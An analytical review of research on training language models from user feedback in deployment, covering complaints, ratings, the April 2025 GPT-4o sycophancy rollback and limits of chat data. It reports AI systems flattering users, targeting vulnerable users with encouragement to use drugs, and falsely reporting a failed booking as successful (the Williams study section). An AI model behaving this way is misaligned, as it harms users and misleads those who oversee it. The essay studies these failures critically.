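Users who complain can explain what was wrong, while a heart only shows that somebody liked something. Jin and colleagues, also at Meta, tried to use those explanations. They worked with WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

A language model sorted the users' messages. About 27 per cent were the first message of a conversation, and 40 per cent were new requests. Another 26.5 per cent were renewed attempts with feedback, such as a correction or an extra instruction, and 4.8 per cent repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25 per cent were praise. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83 per cent of messages. This suggests that in long conversations, people are mostly trying to get what they originally asked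 for.

The 26.5 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as feedback. It rises to 36 per cent if only follow-ups are counted. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection and found that 17 per cent were negative, 1 per cent positive and 82 per cent neutral. Jin and colleagues used a broader definition. In one of their examples of feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there interpret it. The second question may mean that the first answer was incomplete, but the user could just as well have been curious.

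Another of their examples is a clearer complaint. A user asks for a 2,000-word essay, gets a shorter one, and objects that it should have been 2,000 words or more. The method turns a message like this into training data as follows:

1. A language model receives the conversation, its original answer and the complaint, and revises the answer accordingly.
2. A reward model scores both answers, and the researchers discard the revision if it scores lower. They also filter out pairs that seem to come from poor or ambiguous prompts.
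3. The revision becomes the preferred answer to the original request, and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation*. For each pair, it tries to increase

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g₁ − g₂)))

where g₁ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, g₂ is the same for the rejected answer, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. This is the formula that reward models use to predict people's choices, with g in place of the score. The complaint itself does not appear in the request that the model trains on, so the model learns to give the better answer before anyone has to complain. Jin and colleagues also included a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from their earlier conversations.

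In a test, an AI judge compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's preferences into account. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons before training on the revisions and 52 per cent afterwards. In a study with ten people, the trained model beat the starting one 72.6 per cent of the time.

But users' complaints account for only about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain. The model still won 46.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on answers it had rewritten from scratch, without seeing the complaints. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, the complaints added half a point.

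The filtering mattered much more. With it, training on revisions improved the results by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the reward model that did the filtering, which someone first had to train on human preferences.

The experiment may have made the complaints look less useful than they are. The researchers did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with new ones from Llama. The rejected answer is therefore not the one the user complained about. If a user complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short, but Llama's was long enough, Llama would learn the wrong lesson. A company training on its own product's conversations would not have this problem, provided the model had not changed too much since those conversations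 took place.

In a separate experiment on reasoning, average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, but the users were simulated. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the mistakes, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." This shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but real users who need help with a problem may not be able to find the faulty step.

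Jin and colleagues' other method works without a complaint from the user. The model writes 64 answers to the user's request, and a reward model picks the best and worst based on that user's known preferences. This method won 51.3 per cent of the comparisons with ChatGPT, about the same as the revisions.

### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about follow-up messages. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn a complaint, either with or without access to the complaint, and trained smaller models on 20,000 of the results. Access to the complaints mostly helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered scores on WildBench, which contains longer and more complex questions from real users. The largest drop was for Mistral-7B, from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse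 at following detailed requests.

The same study also found that many of the prompts that led to praise on Chatbot Arena were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were praising it for complying. Feedback is also hard to identify. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is fine but the usual way of measuring its value is flawed. They asked two models to improve answers that real users had complained about. Showing the models the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. When only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two versions picked the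 corrected one just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

If AI judges fail to detect the faults that users notice, experiments that rely on them will underestimate the value of feedback. This could explain why, in one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a reward model that was not given the user's complaint scored the rewrite based on that complaint higher only 19 per cent of the time. It explains the fall in WildBench scores less convincingly, because the questions there were new and there was no complaint for the judge to miss.

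The reply also has weaknesses. A model can be expected to fix more problems when someone points them out, and the experiment did not test whether training on the corrections improves answers to other people. For the real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed. They agreed with it much more on a second set of answers, into which the researchers had inserted errors. On that set, complaints raised the smaller model's success rate from 43 to 78 per cent, so users probably do notice things that models miss. Their complaints are valuable, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 48 per cent of them would apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement, which the developer should not apply to all users.

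Peng and colleagues show that a few misleading user reactions can badly damage a reward model. They used follow-up messages to label about 186,000 answers, and a reward model trained on those labels did about as well on standard tests as models trained on purpose-made comparisons. In 572 cases, users had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected those labels. Without these corrections to about 0.3 per cent of the data, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90 to 28.5 per cent. Data from more users would not have fixed this, because the error is systematic.

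Having more users also helps when the amount of data stays the same. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, those drawn from ten times as many people produced better reward models. Jin and colleagues likewise got better results from 1,268 users than from ten users who supplied a similar amount of data. This supports the case for large products, because they have a wide variety of users, which a laboratory usually lacks.

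### Learning directly from the next message

Two methods from 2026 need less preparation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare what a model wrote with what it would have written if it had known how the user would respond. For each word of the answer (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), they calculate

A = log [P(word, given the request and the user's next message) / P(word, given the request alone)]

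A is negative when the user's response makes a word look like a mistake, and training then makes that word less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and objects. Given the objection, the model would have stopped after "yes", so the remaining words get negative values. When the user changes the subject, A stays close to zero and training barely changes the model, which is useful because many messages are new requests.

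Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations preselected for containing feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9, with gains of one to three points on the other tests. With randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval gain was about half as large, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The gains were modest but required no ratings or reward model. The method also adapted to an individual's preferences within about 50 exchanges, though only with simulated users. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

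*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains while people are using it. A second model reads each new message and scores the previous action as good, bad or neither. If the message contains a correction, the second model also turns it into a short hint for training. In tests, again with simulated users, the assistant adapted to a person's preferences in about ten sessions. Wang and colleagues find that the scores and hints complement each other, because scores are available for almost every turn, while useful hints are rarer but contain more information.

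### When the user does not know

All of these methods assume that satisfied users have good reason to be satisfied. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when they don't. A small language model worked on tasks during the day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the reactions of simulated users.

On shopping tasks, where users knew whether they had received the right product, the results depended heavily on interpreting politeness correctly. One version of the separate model treated users' thanks as approval even when the attempt had failed, and performance collapsed in three of five runs. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but they had declined considerably by day 60.

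On customer-service tasks, interpreting users' reactions more accurately did not help. As Kongsilp puts it, a reaction carries no information that the user did not have. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed a booking or issued a refund. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the attempts it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

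The models were very small and the customers artificial, so the 80 per cent figure may not apply to a real product, but the underlying problem does. People can tell immediately whether an answer is too long, ignores an instruction or is unpleasant to read, so premise 2 looks sound for those qualities. But if someone who hasn't yet spoken to the boss says thank you for advice on asking for a raise, that is almost no evidence that the advice works. If the same person returns a week later to say that the boss refused, that is much better evidence, provided the developer can connect it to the original advice.

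## When users reward the wrong behaviour

Uninformative reactions slow learning, but a developer with enough traffic can wait for better ones. The more serious problem, which Premise 3 concerns, is that people's reactions may consistently favour the wrong answer. A model that learns to please them may then become a worse adviser, and adding users will not correct the problem.

### Random error and bias

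Suppose users rate an answer as good or bad, and about half call it good. Single ratings then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of n ratings has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.00005 for 100 million ratings. If the answer flatters people, and this alone raises its share of good ratings by 0.02, the bias is 400 times the standard error.

The expected squared error, when a developer uses the average rating to measure quality, is

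b² + σ²/n

where b is the bias and σ the standard deviation. Only the second term shrinks as ratings accumulate. In this example the two terms are equal at 625 ratings. If one reply in a thousand gets a thumb, ChatGPT collects 625 thumbs in about 22 seconds. After that, most of the error is bias.

A bias that raises every answer's rating equally cancels out when the developer compares two answers, but flattery doesn't, because some answers contain more of it. If an honest answer is really better by 0.01 but its rival gains 0.02 by flattering, the flattering answer leads by 0.01. More ratings then make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion. With 1,000 ratings of each answer, the honest one still comes out ahead by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, that falls to 8 per cent, and with 100,000 it almost never happens.

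Checking whether raters agree won't expose the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate under the same conditions may share a bias and so agree on the wrong ratings.

Training can also turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. If people pick the flattering answer 52 times in 100, a reward model that learns this scores it higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting away from the original model. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training that fully maximises this objective multiplies the odds of flattering by e^(0.08/β). A model that originally flattered in 20 per cent of its answers would then flatter in 55 per cent with β at 0.05, and in 93 per cent with β at 0.02.

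Real answers usually differ in more than how much they agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general condition, which is roughly that training increases agreement if the original model's agreeable answers score higher on average than its other answers. If the agreeable answers are also less accurate, and the reward model scores them lower for it, training can reduce agreement instead.

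### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call such excessive agreement or praise *sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its model updates with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

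Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tried a handful in A/B tests. The best performer was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. By then the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

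OpenAI also has staff talk to each new version before release, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people, but managers gave more weight to its good metrics. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

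The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

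OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May suggested that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to the shift, and memory sometimes made it worse. It is unclear how new the use of these ratings was, since the first explanation describes them as a normal part of shaping the model and the second calls them an additional reward. In a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that their use appeared to be new, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

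The replacement, a March version called GG, had the problem too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from case reports how many would have had one anyway.

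### What the A/B test could show

The A/B test probably measured users' preferences correctly, but it included no measurement that would have counted against flattery. A test with a hundred times as many people would have made the case for release look stronger.

The test also can't show that the thumbs reward caused the flattery, because HH contained several changes. To separate the effects of three changes, a developer has to compare all eight combinations of including or omitting each one. OpenAI has enough traffic for that, but it would also have to score the answers for sycophancy, or it would learn only which combination people liked best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside OpenAI blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users liked. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests it.

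Scale did help after the release. Hundreds of millions of people tried the new version, and by Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem its own checks had missed. It learned this from written complaints and from staff who read them, whereas HH had done better on thumbs ratings and return visits. Public ridicule seems to be a quick way to find glaring faults but a poor way to find moderate ones, since GG, whose flattery was milder, stayed in use for months.

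### How much people like to be agreed with

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured the bias towards agreeable answers in existing collections of human choices. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On Chatbot Arena, voters chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent, and the answers were equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time.

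Some of this is a preference for accuracy, since a good answer agrees with a correct claim. But the more agreeable answer led by 14.2 percentage points on valid factual claims and by 23.4 points on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a good adviser should object. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, the overall lead was only 1.5 points, and the less agreeable answer was slightly ahead on those invalid claims. The size of the bias therefore depends on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to judge. Arena's voters are probably more like a product's ordinary users, which counts against premise 3. These comparisons are not experiments, though, so the more agreeable answer may have been better in other ways.

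Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments that varied whether an AI sided with the user. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged their side to be wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

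| Change with the flattering AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the imagined disputes, participants rated worse advice more highly. The answers they scored highest left them more certain of a position most outsiders thought wrong, and less willing to apologise. Many seem not to have noticed the flattery, since participants were about as likely to call the flattering AI objective or fair as the critical one.

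The second experiment is harder to interpret. Nobody knew who had been at fault in those conflicts, so being less willing to apologise was not always a mistake. The flattering AI was compared with one instructed to condemn the person's behaviour, and a tactful adviser who listened before disagreeing might have scored better than both. People also said only that they would use the AI again, which is weaker evidence than actually returning to it.

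*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes other users who recognised that the AI was flattering them, stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. This could make the bias worse over time, because the people most likely to mark down flattering advice would no longer ask for it.

There is good reason not to blame users for all this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training with three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had been trained on ordinary text and example answers, before they learned from preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that choosing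 the answers one reward model scored highest reduced sycophancy, though that reward model had learned from AI-generated preferences.

These results show that preference training doesn't have to produce flattery and removing user ratings wouldn't eliminate it. They are less informative about deployment traffic, because none of these models learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product.

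### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

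At first, all the users gave feedback that a model could exploit. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people who wanted to use drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, the model told the customer that the booking had succeeded. As in Kongsilp's experiment, the customer couldn't see the error and gave a good rating. When people were unsure about a risky choice, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead with it.

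The last of these behaviours takes some skill. Feedback had made the model more persuasive but its advice worse. Premise 3 may therefore be fairly safe for a developer who only wants to change people's minds, since a changed mind is the result that developer wants.

Most real users would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

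If 2 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were vulnerable in this way, that would be 24 million people. Even if the model misled all of them, a measure averaged over all users would change by at most two percentage points. A weakness found in one user in a thousand would still involve 1.2 million people, enough for a model to learn from. A model could therefore learn to exploit rare vulnerabilities from the same traffic that helps it learn to handle rare situations.

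Because the users were simulated, this shows what can happen but not how often it would. The researchers decided which users were susceptible and what they would reward, and in one setting harmful choices unrealistically turned out well. They trained small models, although the behaviour also appeared in one with 27 billion parameters. Later evidence from live products shows milder effects. Meta's chatbot, which trained on heart reactions from real users, mainly became more cheerful and learned to say "bye".

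Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They did not train these models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so the result shows only that the models can tailor their agreement to a person.

### Combining rewards and measuring flattery

A developer can combine thumbs ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did, and rely on the others to penalise flattery. A small change in the weights can then change which answer scores higher. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward and three points higher on thumbs. The honest answer wins by 0.2 points if the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs 0.2, but loses by 0.2 if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. OpenAI's explanation of April 2025 describes a change of this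 kind but doesn't give the weights.

Combining signals that share the same bias doesn't help either, so the developer needs at least one signal that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattering AI did better on perceived quality, trust and intention to return. In OpenAI's A/B test, stated preferences and actual return visits both favoured HH. Conversation length may be no better as a signal. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, cites research in which conversations tended to be longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions.

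Developers can measure flattery directly and train against it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. That is a large improvement in about three months, though OpenAI may have measured it with a score similar to the one used in training. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) still finds sycophancy on average across 30 tasks, in results that pool GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4o.

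Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when the user pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not. A training method that treats every objection as a correction would presumably increase sycophancy.

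Anthropic then wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people pushed back. The model produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In relationship advice, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things changed too. Still, this is a promising use of deployment traffic, because the developer learned from users which situations went wrong without letting their approval decide what counted as a good answer.

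Automated graders can also be biased towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model to satisfy them. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. They had looked for values likely to have this effect, so ordinary instructions might do less damage, but this needs to be checked.

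### Whether slow judgement returns

Checking answers takes people, who work at human speed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Over several months, they wrote example answers, advised on what makes a good answer and rated answers from different versions. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. ChatGPT receives 1,800 messages in less than a tenth of a second. The reviewers found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the updated version than from GPT-4o.

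An automated grader can apply the clinicians' standard to the conversations they do not read. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader on 398 human-labelled examples, where it matched the labels about 92 per cent of the time, and used it on more than 40,000. Human judgement therefore still lengthens each round, but it is needed mostly when the developer sets a standard or checks a new version.

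The remaining 8 per cent of errors matter more if they are biased in one direction, because a model in training tends to find answers that its grader overrates. People have to inspect those answers again after each round. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers and judged what the model wrote without seeing how the person fared afterwards.

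Expert review works best on faults that somebody has already thought to look for. HH did not have to pass a sycophancy test before release, and the people who sensed a problem had only their impressions to weigh against good metrics. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Both measures slow releases and bring back the kind of judgement that advocates of learning from deployed products hoped to replace with user traffic.

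Users may not reward extra care. When OpenAI tested a feature that helps ChatGPT notice danger building up over a conversation, it found no meaningful preference for answers that used the feature. Some people disliked the less flattering GPT-5 and called it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Pressure to gain users can tempt a company to allow some flattery even if it measures flattery accurately.

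## People, situations and experiments missing from ordinary use

Even a developer that can tell good advice from flattery needs to see the situations in which people use the advice. According to premise 4, deployment traffic contains those situations, including the rare and risky ones. Conversations about negotiating, persuading and managing are common, but when a user asks for help with an email asking a supplier for a discount, the model only discusses the negotiation, and the supplier's reply goes to the user's inbox.

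### What people ask chatbots for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. When they matched work-related messages to a standard list of work activities, the most frequent activity among users in sales jobs was making decisions and solving problems, rather than selling or influencing others.

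The same three uses still led in the summer of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). People at work were more than twice as likely as people outside work to use ChatGPT for "doing", which means asking it to produce something or carry out a task. "Doing" covers editing, coding and analysis, so its growth doesn't show that ChatGPT is dealing with other people on anyone's behalf.

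Requests for personal advice are less common but still plentiful. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic classed about 6 per cent of Claude conversations as users asking what to do in their own lives. Health made up 27 per cent of these, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and personal finance 11 per cent. Users might also rehearse difficult conversations through role-play, but United Nations University reports that games and role-play account for only 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages. That is still about ten million messages a day, though most are presumably not rehearsals.

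These numbers may understate how common commercial negotiation and management are. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage for themselves and excludes company accounts, so it probably undercounts business use.

### Comforting a user, persuading a neighbour, managing a team

Comforting someone suits a chatbot well, because the person whose feelings matter is the one typing. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) describes Anthropic research finding that users often express more positive feelings as these conversations progress. The developer can see that change in the text, but has to infer that the person feels better, that the improvement lasts after the conversation ends and that the chatbot caused it. People tend to seek comfort when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better half an hour later without the chatbot.

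An A/B test, which gives some users a different version of the chatbot, can separate the chatbot's effect from this natural recovery because people recover in both groups. It can't show whether either version helped more than phoning a friend. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22 per cent of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing users afterwards.

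Persuading a third party is harder to learn from. Suppose a user wants a letter asking a neighbour to share the cost of a fence. The developer sees the request, the draft, any corrections and perhaps a thank-you. It must infer whether the neighbour read the letter and whether the letter made any difference. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who compared chatbots with ordinary campaign methods for winning over voters, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. The share of people persuaded is

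P(persuaded) = P(received) × P(accepted, if received)

If 20 per cent of recipients finish a long letter and it convinces half of them, it persuades 10 per cent overall. If 60 per cent finish a shorter letter and it convinces 30 per cent of them, it persuades 18 per cent. The user reads both drafts to the end and may well prefer the long one. A model trained on that preference would learn to write the less effective letter.

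A chatbot can learn something about acceptance by persuading its own users, as Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots do with paid participants. But those participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, while a neighbour who receives a letter hasn't agreed to read it and may throw it away.

Sometimes the user comes back, pastes in the neighbour's reply and asks what to do next. These conversations are valuable, but they are not a fair sample, because users have little reason to return if the neighbour says yes. Suppose 60 letters in 100 succeed. If five of the 60 users who succeeded report back, along with 20 of the 40 who failed, the developer sees a failure rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 40. The developer can still compare two versions of the model, provided users of both versions are equally likely to report a success and equally likely to report a failure.

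The work of managing a team for a year hardly appears in ordinary use. A manager might ask in March how to word a critical review, in June what to do about two colleagues who have stopped speaking, and in October how to announce a redundancy. The developer sees three requests, possibly in unconnected chats, all told from the manager's side. It has to infer what the team thought, what the manager actually said, and whether the review in March led to the quarrel in June. If the manager handles something well and has nothing to ask, the chat history doesn't record it. A thousand managers would bring many more kinds of problems, but their separate requests still wouldn't show how one manager's decision in March affected the team in October.

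### Missing records and what agents could add

Reed thinks gaps like these exist for most economically valuable work. Sites such as GitHub hold enormous collections of the code programmers write, but there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company, or for most other negotiations. Commentary on work is a poor substitute for records of the work itself. Reed's example is the board game Dominion. Players have published plenty of strategy advice, but Claude still isn't great at the game, and Reed suspects that Claude learned in training to write advice that looks good.

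This argument combines two problems. Some records, such as what a manager noticed in a colleague's face, were never made. Others, such as companies' sales emails and call recordings, exist but belong to somebody else. Reed seems to accept this, and argues that organisations holding such data have more power than they realise. A developer that wants those archives needs their owners' permission, but doesn't necessarily need a popular chatbot.

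Reed accepts that AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text, could create the missing records, but only if companies deploy them widely and persuade customers to share the results. For example, an agent that emails the supplier itself and reads the answer has both sides of the negotiation. An AI company could also create records without customers, by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed expects this to be expensive, and progress would still depend on activity in the real world.

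Agents would make premise 4 much more plausible for short written negotiations. But even a complete exchange omits what the other side was thinking. If an agent buys a used car for £9,000, the record looks like a success, although the seller might have accepted £8,000. The developer can't learn that from one sale, but it can randomly assign agents to open with a low offer or a question and compare average prices over thousands of sales. This is a good use of scale because no seller has to reveal their lowest price.

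An agent with access to a firm's messages, calendar and project files could follow a management decision from March to October. It would miss conversations over lunch, but it would see far more than a chatbot that a manager consults three times a year. The firm would have to give the agent that access and then let the developer train on what it saw.

### Who leaves, who stays and who never joins

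Dissatisfied users can stop using a product, so the users who remain can make it seem more popular than it was among everyone who tried it. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant that gives blunt advice, and half of them like bluntness. A month later, 400 of those who like it and 100 of those who don't are still using the assistant. Bluntness now appears to have 80 per cent support. If the developer then makes the assistant blunter, more of the 100 who dislike bluntness will leave, and support will rise again.

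The developer can avoid part of this mistake by counting everyone it assigned to each version, including those who left. It would then notice that half the original group had gone, but it may not find out why, because few people rate anything. Aggregate statistics can also leave such people out for good reasons. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages after six months, but this figure excludes people who sent nothing in the 28 days after signing up. Nobody can calculate a percentage increase from zero, but OpenAI might have learned something about its product from those people.

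ChatGPT's users are becoming more like the rest of humanity in some respects. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025, according to OpenAI. This broader mix of users helps with learning skills that concern users themselves, such as tutoring.

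Scale helps less when the skill concerns people who would never open a chatbot. A boss who dislikes AI may react badly to a letter that sounds like AI, and the users who ask for such letters can't stand in for that boss. Users may also judge advice by unusual standards. Anthropic reports that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. They may be grateful for advice that a lawyer's regular client would find inadequate.

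### Permission to train on conversations

In 2025 Anthropic began asking ordinary users to let it train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers chats and coding sessions on the free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they couldn't keep using Claude without choosing. Anthropic keeps the chats of those who agree for five years, instead of the usual 30 days. The change covers only new and resumed chats, and Anthropic doesn't use chats that people delete.

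Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change less favorably, noting that Anthropic previously trained on a person's chats only if that person had switched the setting on, and now may do so unless they switch it off. Wheeler, who tracks companies' terms for the Open Terms Archive, adds that Anthropic may still process some content from people who opt out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the default probably greatly affects how much data Anthropic collects, since many people don't change default settings.

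Opt-outs may not greatly reduce the amount of training data, but they could make rare situations rarer in it. Suppose a developer may use 80 per cent of ordinary chats but only 40 per cent of those about being sacked, because people in that position are more likely to opt out or delete the conversation. If one chat in 1,000 is about being sacked, only about one in 2,000 of the chats available for training would be.

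Excluding organisations matters more for management and negotiation. Anthropic's change doesn't apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. An agent that spends a year inside a firm would normally work under terms like these, so Anthropic would usually be unable to use the fullest records of management under this policy.

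On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel predicted that once models learn mainly from real use, AI companies may bargain for such data by subsidising customers who allow training, much as Google gives away search. They would pay most for data from difficult, economically important work, and might keep their best models from firms that refuse to allow training.

Offering a discount in return for permission to learn from a company's interactions seems likely to work on some firms, though perhaps not the most informative ones. A company with an excellent negotiating team has good reason not to teach its methods to a model that its competitors can use. The discount also secures permission only from the company receiving it. The supplier in the email exchange hasn't agreed to anything, and the employees whose manager consults the agent may not have been asked.

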